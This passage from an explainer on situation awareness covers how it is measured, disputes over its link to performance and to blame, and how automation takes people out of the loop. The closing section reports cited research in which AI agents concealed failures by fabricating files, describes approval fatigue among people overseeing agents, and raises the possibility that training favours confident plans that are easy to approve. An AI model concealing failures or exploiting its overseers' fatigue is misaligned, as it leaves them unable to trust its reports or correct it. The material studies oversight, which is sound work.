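The reply to the second objection is that people with better working memory do not get better SAGAT scores. Endsley examined the studies that tested this and found no support for a relationship. This fits her finding that expert pilots can retrieve their awareness of a situation from long-term memory. If experts store the situation as a meaningful pattern, they should still remember most of it when the screen goes blank. Novices have fewer such patterns, so the reply is probably weaker for them. The reply also does not cover operators who never tried to remember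 a number because it was always on the screen. Whether they lack awareness depends on whether awareness has to be in a person's head, which memory experiments cannot settle.

### How sensitive SAGAT and SPAM are

A measure is sensitive if it detects real differences in awareness. Endsley looked at studies in which researchers had reason to expect a difference, for example between experts and novices or between two displays, and counted how often the measure detected it. SAGAT did so in 130 of 152 studies (85.5%), and in 94% of the 64 studies that had followed the intended procedure, with real freezes, an adequate sample and separate scores for each level or question. SPAM's sensitivity was 64%.

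The fairer comparison is between 85.5% and 64%, because the 94% comes from a selected group of studies. The selection may also have raised that figure for reasons unrelated to careful procedure. Endsley gave a study credit if at least one of its results was significant, and a study that scores each level or question separately has more results that could be. With three independent tests and no real difference, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. With ten tests, it is about 40%. SAGAT studies could therefore score higher than SPAM studies partly by running more tests.

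*Measuring Situation Awareness* recommends SAGAT as current best practice because no other measure has as much evidence behind it. It notes that this evidence comes from reviews by Endsley, who invented SAGAT, although the 200 or more studies in them come from many different researchers. There is little evidence that SAGAT gives consistent results. In one study of nursing students, Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to a test's questions correlate, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, and researchers usually want at least 0.70. Low correlation is less of a problem here than in a personality test, since an air traffic controller can know one aircraft's height and not another's, but it does make the total score noisy.

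### How strongly awareness predicts performance

The case for measuring awareness depends partly on its connection with performance. The National Academies cite Endsley's review for 47 studies in which awareness predicted performance, meaning that people with better awareness scores also tended to perform better. The relevant appendix lists only 46 papers, so the 47 are probably comparisons within them. Researchers express the relationship between awareness and performance as a correlation, *r*, which ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in one score that goes with variation in the other.

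In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) criticised two steps in the method of Endsley's review before it appeared in print.

One was the scoring of papers. A paper got a full point if it reported at least one significant positive correlation between any awareness score and any measure of performance, and half a point if its best result fell just short of significance. It got zero only if every correlation failed. The typical paper had 24 participants and three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, a single test on 24 people has a 41% chance of reaching significance. The chance that at least one of three independent tests does so is

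1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79.

So about four papers in five would get the full point even though most individual tests failed. A paper with ten correlations would almost always get it.

The other step was averaging the correlations. Endsley included only those that were significant or nearly so. With 24 participants, a correlation has to be about 0.27 to be nearly significant, so the average for a paper of that size could not be lower, even if the true correlation was. Her averages were 0.46 for SAGAT, 0.41 for SPAM and 0.53 for questions at the end of a trial, or about 0.46 overall. Bakdash and colleagues used all 241 correlations from 38 of the 46 papers and got an average of 0.29. Endsley's filter would have dropped about half of those correlations.

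Endsley filtered because "Not all SA is relevant to all performance measures", which is surely true of the work being studied. Knowing the fuel level should not make a pilot quicker at tuning a radio, and averaging in such pairs will understate how much the relevant knowledge matters. But she identified the relevant pairs by their results, so a pair counted as relevant could never turn out to be unrelated. Researchers could avoid this by writing down, before they collect data, which questions should predict which outcomes.

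Bakdash (2021) and five co-authors then carried out a full meta-analysis. Their systematic literature search found 678 correlations between awareness and performance in 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. The average correlation was 0.26, but individual correlations could plausibly lie between −0.15 and 0.60, so in some settings better awareness scores went with slightly worse performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a separate analysis of 87 studies, also describes the link with performance as moderate and positive.

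The two sides are therefore answering different questions. Endsley shows that in most studies at least one awareness score correlates with at least one measure of performance. Bakdash and his co-authors show that the typical correlation between awareness scores and performance is weak. Their figure of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variation, compared with 21% for a correlation of 0.46. Even 0.26 may be too high, because 14 of the papers covered by the 2020 critique mentioned 139 further results without giving the numbers, often saying only that they were not significant.

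Noisy tests make the correlation between awareness and performance look weaker than it is. If the awareness score had a reliability of 0.6 and the performance score 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.26 would imply one of about 0.38 between awareness and performance themselves (0.26 divided by the square root of 0.6 × 0.8). Endsley's model also predicts a loose link, since it allows for luck, caution and bad decisions by well-informed people. But neither point helps a tester who has only the scores. Bakdash and his co-authors warn that a change that improves awareness may not meaningfully improve performance, so a tester who cares about both has to measure both.

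### Estimating awareness without questions

Freezes are impossible in a real cockpit or control room, so researchers have tried to estimate awareness from signals they can record continuously. Smith and colleagues fitted 31 people with sensors that recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG), blood oxygen in the front of the brain, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance. The participants did the NASA cockpit task for 24 minutes, during which the researchers froze it 12 times and asked 18 yes-or-no questions each time. The researchers then trained statistical models to predict the participants' scores on these questions from the signals.

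They report accuracy as *Q*², calculated on data held back from training:

*Q*² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences from the mean score).

A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. The simplest models, which pooled all the signals, reached 0.14 for Level 1, 0.00 for Level 2, 0.26 for Level 3 and 0.36 for the total. Models that made a separate prediction from each sensor and then combined the predictions reached 0.41 for the total, and a version using only EEG and eye movements reached 0.48. None of 50 models trained on shuffled scores did as well as those trained on the real scores, so the signals carry some information about awareness. Smith and colleagues say this information may not yet be enough for practical use.

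The accuracy for a new user could be much lower. Every participant contributed data to both the training and the test sets, so the models were never tested on someone new. The researchers also smoothed the scores by averaging each trial with the one before and the one after. Neighbouring scores therefore share some answers, which could raise the measured accuracy when one score was in the training set and the other in the test set. Shuffling the scores removes this effect along with the real signal, so the comparison with shuffled models does not rule the effect out.

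Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, calculated the probability that a nuclear control room operator's awareness is adequate. They reviewed 212 reports of events at Chinese plants and identified 11 factors that affect awareness, including training, teamwork, stress and the time available. Experts judged how much each factor matters. The researchers built these judgements into a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that calculates the probability of each state from the factors that influence it and from the state a moment earlier. The model uses skin conductance to update its estimate of stress and pupil size to update its estimate of attention.

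Chen and colleagues tested the model on 41 people, 33 of them licensed operators, during a simulated rupture of a steam generator tube. Its estimates were within about 2% of the SAGAT scores, but those scores only ranged from 0.778 to 0.791 over the whole scenario. A constant guess of 0.785 would have been closer than the model at all four points in the comparison. The model did get the slight downward trend right. They describe only two pauses for SAGAT questions, so it is unclear how the comparison came to have four points.

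They also compared the model's output with the operators' SART ratings, found no significant difference (*p* = 0.385), and called the two statistically equivalent. The lack of a significant difference does not establish equivalence, particularly with so few data points. A separate neural network, trained to predict overall SART ratings from the 11 factors, had an average error of 13.8%, and even without error it would predict only what operators believe about their own awareness.

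An eye tracker could still have helped the controller with the two airliners by detecting that the controller had not looked at the northbound aircraft's label for two minutes. Software could then have prompted a look before the aircraft got close. But the eye tracker could not have shown that the controller believed the aircraft was at 34,000 feet. Someone would have had to ask the controller to learn that.

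## Disputes over the model: circularity, blame and shared awareness

After an accident, investigators cannot pause the work and ask people what they believe, so they often infer it from the outcome. If a crew flew into a hill, for example, they may conclude that the crew must not have known the hill was there. Some critics of Endsley's model think this reasoning explains nothing and gets people blamed unfairly. Others think the model describes the mind wrongly, or that awareness does not belong to one person.

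### Does lost awareness explain anything?

If the controller lets the two airliners come within four miles of each other, an investigator might conclude that the controller lost situation awareness. But if the only evidence for the loss is that the aircraft came too close, the investigator has restated the event without explaining it.

The best-known version of this objection comes from the American psychologist John Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*. Flach accepts that the term describes something real, but warns that as a causal explanation it is a "simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer". In a chapter in Garland and Endsley, he compares it with caloric, a substance that scientists once thought flowed from hot objects to cold ones. The temperature differences were real, and the calorie is still a useful unit, but caloric didn't exist. Similarly, pilots differ in how well they keep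 up with events, but that doesn't mean the difference is explained by how much awareness they contain. Charles Billings agrees in the same volume, arguing that diverted attention or too little time to get the data might cause an accident, but that deficient awareness doesn't "cause" anything.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, criticize more broadly the everyday ideas about the mind that researchers treat as science. Their main example is complacency. They argue that such ideas replace one label with another instead of breaking it down into things researchers can measure, that no observation could prove them wrong, and that people soon apply them to situations they do not fit. Loose talk of situation awareness invites the same criticisms. If every operator who misses an alarm has lost awareness and every operator who catches it has kept it, no result can count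 against the idea. Dekker and Hollnagel want researchers to pay less attention to inferred states of mind and more to how people perform.

Explaining an accident by loss of situation awareness can be circular. An investigator may say that a pilot lost awareness through complacency, and then cite the loss of awareness as evidence of the complacency. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has flown airliners, credits Flach with pointing out this circularity in *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015). He thinks American investigators reasoned this way when they explained why a crew took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 people.

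In 2008 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who had devised the four-stage scheme for automation, replied to the folk-model charge. They argued that researchers can measure situation awareness separately from performance and check it against a known truth, so claims about it can be shown to be false. They made a similar case for mental workload and trust in automation, and cited many experiments on all three.

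SAGAT illustrates their reply. In the case of the two airliners, the controller's answers showed a false belief about the northbound aircraft's height before that belief had led to any error, and it might never have led to one. Another controller could answer every question correctly and still let the aircraft get too close.

Bakdash and his co-authors found an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to predict one from the other, but it is some evidence that the two are separate, even allowing for noise in the tests. If awareness scores were only another measure of errors, they would match errors almost perfectly.

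The reply works much better for experiments than for accident investigations, which supply most of the critics' examples. Judgements made after an accident, such as those behind Endsley's accident figures, may be right in most cases, but "loss of awareness" is a guess about what people believed unless the investigator has evidence other than the error itself. One example would be a cockpit recording in which the crew read out the wrong altitude a minute before the crash.

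Measuring awareness separately from performance also does not show whether poor awareness causes poor performance, since a difficult scenario can lower both. Explanations of particular cases are more useful when they are specific. For example, an investigator might find that the controller believed the aircraft was 1,400 feet higher than it was because the controller assumed a normal climb rate and did not check the label. Flach's objection does not apply to this causal explanation, because evidence could contradict it, and adding that the controller "lost situation awareness" would not explain anything more.

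### Is the model linear, and does it leave out the process?

In *State-of-Science*, a review of theories of situation awareness, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues find a "linear or sequential flavour" in definitions like Endsley's, though they admit that the point is contentious. They say such models assume that people take in information, process it, act and get feedback. But people often act on expectation with very little input, as experienced drivers do on familiar roads. Expectation can also override what is in front of them, such as when an operator gives a machine a command that would be right in a different mode.

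In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley attributes this and other criticisms to misreadings of her model. She says the three levels are increasing degrees of awareness, and people need not pass through them in order. Someone who understands what is happening has better awareness than someone who has only read the figures. She also points out that her model includes a feedback loop, in which people gather information and act on their surroundings. In *Situation Awareness* (2015), Christopher Wickens, who had co-written the 2008 reply, agrees with her list of fallacies.

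Most of the charge of linearity fails because Endsley's 1995 theory already allowed for people who act on expectations and default values. Stanton and colleagues concede that mainstream models acknowledge the role of expectations, but say people tend to forget this in common use of the concept.

The complaint that the model treats awareness as a product is harder to dismiss, because Endsley does so deliberately. She calls the state of knowledge "situation awareness" and the processes that produce it "situation assessment". In his chapter in Garland and Endsley, Flach says that researchers who try to separate the product from the process show low awareness of their own subject, and that reducing awareness to one stage of information processing would be "a major blunder". Twenty years later, in his commentary *Situation Awareness* (2015), Flach still prefers a view in which mind and matter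 form a single system.

The main alternative to Endsley's account, by Smith and Hancock, also dates from 1995. Stanton, Salmon and Walker, in *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models*, trace it to the psychologist Ulric Neisser's idea of a perceptual cycle. In this cycle, a person's knowledge directs what they do. Their actions turn up new information or change the surroundings, and this changes what they know. On this view, awareness arises as the person and the world interact, so it is not wholly in either.

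The difference matters for measurement. Suppose two controllers know the northbound aircraft's height when the simulation freezes. One checks the label every 30 seconds, while the other happened to glance at it a moment ago. They get the same SAGAT score, although the second controller's knowledge will probably soon be out of date. Endsley's distinction allows researchers to study the checking as well, for instance with an eye tracker, but the score does not include it. Her answer therefore clarifies what she means by the term but does not show that measuring the product is enough. Lundberg (2015), in *Situation Awareness Systems, States and Processes*, keeps the distinction and tries to describe how the processes depend on the states.

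People also change the situation they are trying to predict. A controller who foresees a conflict gives an instruction, and the conflict never happens. Anyone who scored the forecast against later events would mark it wrong. A good Level 3 question is therefore about what will happen if nobody gives a new instruction.

Stanton and colleagues also question scoring people against a single truth. They cite evidence that better mental representations are often simpler, because experts group details into larger patterns. An expert controller may remember only that the northbound aircraft has to stay below the other one, and lose marks for not knowing its exact altitude. Endsley's method partly allows for this by basing questions on the role's goals and accepting answers within a tolerance. But the analyst still has to decide in advance whether an expert needs the exact altitude, and wrongly requiring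 it will make good controllers look unaware.

### Hindsight and blame

Dekker's most serious objection is moral. After an accident, everyone knows which facts mattered. Usually some of those facts were available, but the people involved missed them or did not see their importance. Dekker argues that a "loss of situation awareness" is only the difference between what the operator knew then and what the investigator knows now, a difference anyone can find afterwards. If a professional also has a duty to stay aware, that difference counts as a fault, and possibly a crime.

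In a Canadian criminal case, prosecutors said that an operator had lost situation awareness and had therefore been criminally negligent in an accident that killed two people. A coroner used the same phrase about an American jet crew who killed three British soldiers in Afghanistan in 2007 after mistaking one village for another. Dekker also writes that 85% of the reports produced by Australia's transport safety investigators in 1996 referred to a loss of situation awareness.

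In an editorial for the air traffic safety magazine HindSight (2016), Dekker describes a collision between two US Navy F/A-18s over the western Pacific in September 2014. Rescuers found one pilot but not the other, Lieutenant Nathan Poloski. Half a year later, the Navy concluded that Poloski should have shown more situational awareness by looking outside and not relying only on his instruments. Both jets sank in water kilometres deep. According to Poloski's aunt, a retired trial lawyer, the Navy never recovered or inspected them and did not release their maintenance records.

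Dekker also imagines a lawyer questioning a doctor whose patient has died. The lawyer quotes the first sentence of the 2013 anaesthesia article that Endsley co-wrote, which says that accurate situation awareness is integral to optimal performance. The doctor agrees. The lawyer then asks whether the doctor knew that a combination of drugs had harmed this patient 18 years earlier in another state. The doctor did not know, and so seems to have admitted to falling short.

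Richard Pew's distinction between ideal and attainable awareness provides a partial answer. In his chapter in Garland and Endsley, Pew says it does not seem fair to judge crew members against a goal nobody could achieve in practice. He would consider what information was available and normal human limits. By that standard, the imaginary doctor has done nothing wrong unless the old record was available. But hindsight can distort this judgement too, because a figure on a crowded screen looks easy to notice once somebody knows it mattered.

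Investigators can also use Endsley's model to move blame away from the operator, as she did with the crew of the *Vincennes*. Dekker wants investigators to start from the gap between what was available and what people noticed, then find out what those people were trying to do and why it made sense to look where they looked. Someone applying Endsley's model carefully would ask much the same questions, since she explains attention by goals and expectations. Dekker thinks an investigator who had answered them would no longer need the term "situation awareness".

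The objection is weaker against experiments, because the experimenter chooses the questions before anyone knows what will go wrong. It is still serious for decision support. The person formally makes the decision, so an organisation can blame them for not knowing something the tool's designers left off the screen.

### Awareness as a property of the whole system

*Is situation awareness all in the mind* distinguishes three views of where awareness is found. Psychologists place it in people's minds, engineers place it in the objects and displays that people use, and researchers in systems ergonomics place it in the interaction between people and their artefacts. Distributed situation awareness is based on the third view. *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) defines it as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system". Both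 people and devices can hold this knowledge.

Analysts who use this approach record what information passes between people and machines, and draw a network of the facts in use and the links between them. From this they can work out which person or device had access to each fact at each stage, without having to find out everything in one person's head. The approach assumes that people normally rely on colleagues and machines for information they don't remember themselves.

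Stanton and colleagues use the loss of Air France 447 as an example. Ice blocked the three tubes that measured the airliner's speed, so the automation lost its airspeed data and the autopilot disconnected. The crew did not know why it had disconnected, what control inputs to make, or that the aircraft had stalled and was falling fast. An analyst who looked only at the pilots would miss that the automation lacked data before they did, and might overlook how little information it gave them about why the autopilot had disconnected.

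Salmon, Walker and Stanton (2015), in *Broken components versus broken systems*, offer the approach as an answer to Dekker. They conclude that the system, rather than the truck driver, lost awareness in a collision at Kerang, Australia, where a truck hit a passenger train at a level crossing and 11 passengers died. The driver had used the crossing once a week for seven years without meeting a train. He checked the warning lights but did not perceive them as flashing. Earlier near misses at the crossing had not led to adequate communication across the rail system, a risk assessment had not raised enough concern, and features of the site hid the train.

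Prosecutors accused the driver of failing to keep a proper lookout, and a jury acquitted him. The charge did not need a theory of situation awareness, so dropping the term would not end this kind of blame. Analysts can also examine the system and still accept that the driver was unaware of the train. His false belief and the poor crossing can both be part of the explanation.

Endsley rejects the idea that a device can have awareness. She argues that a display holds data, but "Inanimate objects do not have 'awareness'", and that her critics confuse the sources of awareness with awareness itself. She also worries that if people attribute awareness to the system, they will consider that awareness sufficient as long as the necessary fact is somewhere in the system.

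Part of this dispute is about the word "awareness". Analysts could say that a display holds information, rather than awareness, and draw the same network. The word seems especially stretched when Salmon and Plant (2022) extend the approach to whole societies, using the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. The 2006 definition addresses Endsley's other worry by referring to knowledge for a specific task. At Kerang, information about the near misses had to reach the people who could act on it, not just someone in the rail system. But the two accounts still differ on how much has to reach the person making the decision.

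### A fact that the tool has and the controller lacks

Suppose the controller now has a tool that tracks climb rates and recommends instructions. The tool has recorded that the northbound aircraft is climbing at 800 feet a minute, but it does not display the rate or explain its recommendations. The controller still assumes 1,500 feet a minute. The tool recommends stopping the climb at 34,000 feet, the controller gives the instruction, and the aircraft pass safely, 1,000 feet apart.

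In Endsley's account there is a defect even though the outcome was good, because the controller has a false belief about the climb and cannot explain why the instruction was necessary. A designer who followed this account would show the actual climb rate and the predicted conflict beside the recommendation, then test whether controllers had noticed and understood them.

In the distributed account, the system has no clear defect so far. The tool had the climb rate it needed to find the conflict, and the controller received the necessary instruction for the pilot in time. Adding the climb rate to the display might even make the system worse if it distracted a controller busy with a dozen other aircraft.

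Six minutes after the start, the airliners are nearly nine miles apart and moving away from each other, so the northbound one can climb again. Just then, the tool stops working. A westbound aircraft, level at 36,000 feet, will cross the northbound one's path in three minutes. The controller expects the northbound aircraft to reach 37,000 feet in two minutes, which would put it 1,000 feet above the other, and tells the pilot to climb. But it climbs at only 800 feet a minute, so it will be at 36,400 feet when their paths cross.

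Both accounts now identify a defect. For Endsley, it is the false belief that the controller has had from the beginning. In the distributed account, it is that the tool did not pass the climb rate to the controller when the controller began to need it. A designer could fix this without displaying the rate all the time. For example, the tool could send a list of unusually slow climbs as it shuts down, or pilots could be required to report them. A backup computer might also take over, and then the controller would still not need the rate.

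Stanton and colleagues recommend choosing the model to suit the problem, and here the choice depends on which failures the designer expects. The distributed solution leaves the controller with less to watch during normal work, and may be better if the tool always signals when it is failing. But a tool that has recorded the wrong climb rate will not detect the error, so it will not send a warning. The controller can catch that mistake only by knowing something about the climb from a source other than the recommendation.

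## How automation takes people out of the loop

People who do a job by hand pick up knowledge of the situation as they work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation removes this source of knowledge while making the knowledge more necessary.

Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from cockpits. She says designers may see the operator as unreliable and so try to automate the operator out of the system. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the automation and take over when it fails. The operator has little to do on most days, but gets the hardest problems when something goes wrong.

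### What operators lose when they stop operating

An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Skills fade without use, and Bainbridge points out that an expert who has spent a long time watching a machine may be a novice again when taking over. By then something is probably wrong with the plant too, and the operator cannot easily tell whether the fault or clumsy control is causing the swings.

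General knowledge of the plant, which Endsley would call a mental model, fades in a similar way. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would never acquire.

Operators also lose their picture of the current situation. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they built up a set of predictions and decisions they expected to need, rather than a list of readings. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine has none of this and must act on very little information.

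How much an operator's lack of situation awareness matters depends on how fast the failure develops. If a fault develops within a few seconds and without warning, even a well-informed operator cannot respond in time, so Bainbridge wants reliable automatic protection. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, the operator has time to work out what is happening. Poor situation awareness probably does most harm between these extremes, when the operator has time to act but too little time to understand the situation first.

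Bainbridge also calls monitoring an "impossible task" when the computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The person cannot check such decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

Bainbridge also did not think that having the computer give advice instead of taking control would solve the problem. People who follow advice react more slowly than people who work out what to do themselves, and they get no practice in thinking the problem through. Keeping operators fully involved can also cause problems. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse. The operators still made all the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

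Her paper describes what people lose, but it does not separate the ways they lose their picture of the situation. Endsley and her colleague Esin Kiris did so in 1995, attributing the loss to poor vigilance and complacency, a shift from active to passive processing, and changes in the feedback the operator receives.

### Vigilance and complacency

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching something when little is happening. Bainbridge cites experiments Mackworth published in 1950 as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot do this effectively for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines MD-80 took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats in the wrong position. The crew had not checked them, the warning system failed, and only one person on board survived the crash.

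Complacency can look like poor vigilance, but it has a different cause. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, link vigilance problems to prolonged monitoring, and complacency to too much trust in automation that usually works. An operator can be complacent in the first minute of a shift, while one who distrusts the machine may still miss a signal after two hours of watching. A break would help with the lapse in vigilance but not with the complacency.

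Very reliable tools give people little reason to keep checking their output. Suppose a tool gives a controller 200 recommendations per shift, and one in 10,000 is wrong. The controller will see a wrong one about once every 50 shifts, and every check in between will confirm that the tool was right.

A controller can reasonably check such a tool less often, because checking takes time away from other aircraft. This becomes complacency only when the controller checks less often than the error rate and the consequences of an error would justify. A missed error does not prove complacency, since someone who checks as often as they should will still miss some. Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint that complacency is only a label therefore applies to investigators who infer it from the miss alone. It applies less to a researcher who works out in advance how often people should check the underlying data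 and then records how often they do.

Organisations often install automation so that people can do other work. The National Academies warn that these competing tasks draw attention away from overseeing the automation.

All of this harms Level 1 (perception) first, because the person does not look. It then harms the higher levels, because the person relies on an old value or a default, as the controller did with the climb rate.

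People may not realise how much automation has affected their awareness. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) cites a study by Nordhoff and colleagues in which 46% of Tesla drivers believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, yet 45% reported more complacency and 21% said they relied on it too much. Endsley suggests that the improvement and the complacency could both be real, but at different times. Drivers who do not have to steer can look around more, but may also let their attention drift, so their awareness becomes more variable. This is risky because drivers who do not notice the drift have no reason to be more cautious.

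### From active to passive processing

People can look at the right information and still not work out what it means. Kaber and Endsley describe a "passive information processor", who scans the displays, watches what a computer does and accepts or rejects it, but no longer plans, makes decisions or selects responses. Bainbridge had noticed a simple case of this. Operators were traditionally made to fill in a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

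Her account of what operators keep in their heads suggests why. If their picture of the process consists largely of predictions and decisions they made in order to control it, an operator who has nothing to decide has less reason to make the predictions. The harm is mainly to Level 2 and carries over to Level 3.

Endsley and Kiris tested the effect with a car navigation task. An expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, automated the decisions to different extents. Depending on the condition, the system was absent, recommended an option, acted once the participant consented, acted unless the participant vetoed it, or acted alone. The researchers measured participants' situation awareness and then had the system fail, so that participants had to decide for themselves.

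Participants had poorer situation awareness when the task was automated, and poorer awareness was associated with slower decisions after the automation failed. The loss of awareness was smaller when participants kept more control. It was mainly a loss of comprehension, as perception did not fall significantly.

This pattern is difficult to explain by inattention alone, because participants who had simply stopped watching should have known less about the basic facts as well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. Participants had taken in the information but had not worked out what it meant for their task.

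The result suggests that an attentive person can still be out of the loop. A test limited to recording where participants looked, or to collecting individual readings from them, might not have revealed the problem. This matters particularly for decision support because its users are usually looking at the screen. The result does not show that automation leaves perception unharmed, since an effect could have been too small for the experiment to detect, and boredom and trust have much less time to develop in a laboratory session than over months of work.

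### Changed or missing feedback

Automation can remove information that people used to get from doing the work. Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller can "camouflage" a fault by correcting for it. The operator sees no trend until the fault is too large for the controller to correct.

Kaber and Endsley give the example of a China Airlines Boeing 747 flying over the Pacific in 1985. One engine lost power, and the autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust, which hid the growing imbalance from the pilots. Once the autopilot was no longer in control, the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Had a pilot been flying by hand, the effort of keeping the aircraft straight would have been a warning. To counter this kind of masking, Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems also monitor for unusual changes in the process, and that they "should fail obviously".

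A similar loss could occur in air traffic control. If the tool sends instructions directly to the aircraft and processes the pilots' replies itself, the controller is no longer waiting for the northbound pilot's report and so loses its absence as a cue. The absence of something expected was the kind of cue that worked best in Debra Jones's experiment.

Missing feedback harms perception (Level 1) because the facts never reach the operator. Operators also need feedback about the automation itself. In the slides of *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, Endsley (2018) gives typical questions from confused operators, such as "What's it doing?" and "Why did it do that?" An operator who cannot answer them may read every instrument correctly and still misunderstand the situation (Level 2) or fail to predict the machine's next action (Level 3).

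In her 2023 article, Endsley cites a review by Gawron that found 26 automation-related accidents among major air carriers between 1972 and 2013. In each, the pilots had serious difficulty understanding what the automation was doing and interacting with it correctly. These accidents show that confusion about automation can persist even among professionals with extensive training. The count does not measure how often automation confuses pilots, since it leaves out flights on which they were confused but recovered.

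### The automation conundrum

People tend to become more complacent as a system becomes more reliable, and more passive as it takes over more of the work. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley combined findings like these into what she calls the automation conundrum. The more automated a system is, and the more reliable and robust its automation, the less likely the people overseeing it are to know critical information and be able to take over. She considers a system more automated when it uses automation for more functions, for longer periods, at higher levels or over longer sequences of tasks.

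The number of errors that get through depends on how many the machine makes and how many the person misses, so the conundrum does not imply that better automation makes the whole system less safe, though it can. Suppose a tool makes one error in 1,000 recommendations and its user misses 5% of the errors. In 100,000 recommendations, the tool makes 100 errors and five get through. An improved version makes only one error in 10,000, but its user has come to rely on it and misses 80% of the errors. In the same number of recommendations, it makes ten errors and eight get through.

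If the first user had missed 20% of the errors, 20 would have got through. The improved tool makes only ten errors in total, so it would then be safer even if its user caught none of them. In this simple calculation, a more reliable tool can do net harm only if people were catching nearly all of the old tool's errors. Organisations with very attentive staff therefore have the most to lose. However, the calculation treats all errors as equally serious, and the rare errors of a good tool may be the hardest for people to handle.

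Endsley's oversight model combines the factors that affect whether a person can supervise automation. Trust and competing tasks influence how much attention the person gives the system. Trust depends on how reliable, understandable and predictable the system is, how recently it failed, and how confident the person is in their own ability to do the task. The person's engagement depends on how much the machine does, whether control passes back and forth over time, and how detailed the person's instructions have to be. The interface determines whether the person can see what the automation is doing, notice when it reaches its limits, and take over smoothly.

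These factors can reinforce one another. Endsley says that well-founded trust requires situation awareness, because the person must know whether the system is working, has good data and is operating within the conditions it was designed for. But someone who trusts the system checks it less often, and so is less likely to notice evidence that would reduce that trust.

In 2023 Endsley listed five ironies of AI, the first being that it is "still not that intelligent". That is less true now, but according to her automation conundrum, more capable AI should make oversight harder.

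### People who approve the actions of AI agents

AI agents are programs that work towards a goal through many steps, such as writing and testing software, with little human direction. Many ask the user for permission before taking certain actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to these users. Their thesis is that "oversight degrades the overseer".

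Mitchell and colleagues describe users who have to pursue their own goals while judging whether each of an agent's steps is correct and safe. The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can review them. After many routine requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which the researchers call approval fatigue. This is a new form of the vigilance and complacency problem. Approving a plan that an agent wrote is also a clear case of passive processing.

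Feedback may be worse than it was with older automation, because much of what the user knows about the agent's work comes from the agent's own account. An autopilot could mask a fault by correcting for it, but it did not write an account of what it had done. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or substituting other sources for ones they could not reach.

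*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and contains no experiment of its own. The closest evidence it cites on people overseeing agents is a study of experienced software developers by Dhanorkar and colleagues. The developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also became distant from the code they had to review. These findings fit Endsley's account of people who lose track of a situation. But a developer could make these assumptions on the first day with an agent, so the assumptions alone do not show that overseeing agents reduces people's ability.

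Mitchell and colleagues also cite studies on lasting effects, which link extended AI use to weaker skills and less critical thinking. Much of this evidence comes from people who used AI to do a task rather than to oversee an agent. In one study, EEG showed less connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay with help is quite different from deciding whether an agent may delete a file, and a difference in brain activity during the task is not evidence of lasting harm.

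Bainbridge distinguished an operator's loss of awareness of the current process from the loss of skill and knowledge over months or years. The evidence on agents is more persuasive for the first loss than for the second. To test whether working with agents causes the second, researchers could randomly assign people to approve an agent's actions or do the same work themselves for several months, then compare how well both groups find errors and complete the task without help.

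Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise partway through a longer plan. They also doubt that people can adapt fast enough, since agents' abilities keep changing. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt.

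Mitchell and colleagues also describe a risk that goes beyond Endsley's model. Developers may count users' approvals as success when they train or evaluate agents. If tired users approve plans that are confident and easy to skim, training can favour such plans, which make careful review even less likely. The user's poor awareness would then affect the machine as well as the user's own decisions. They present this feedback loop as a possibility, not an observed effect.

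Some of their remedies are close to Bainbridge's. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, and they want overseers to do the underlying task regularly without AI. They also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether the overseer catches them. Bainbridge thought artificially increasing the rate of computer failures would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting the system. Telling overseers that some errors are planted might avoid this, but they could then become good at spotting planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

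## How the loss depends on what is automated, and how much

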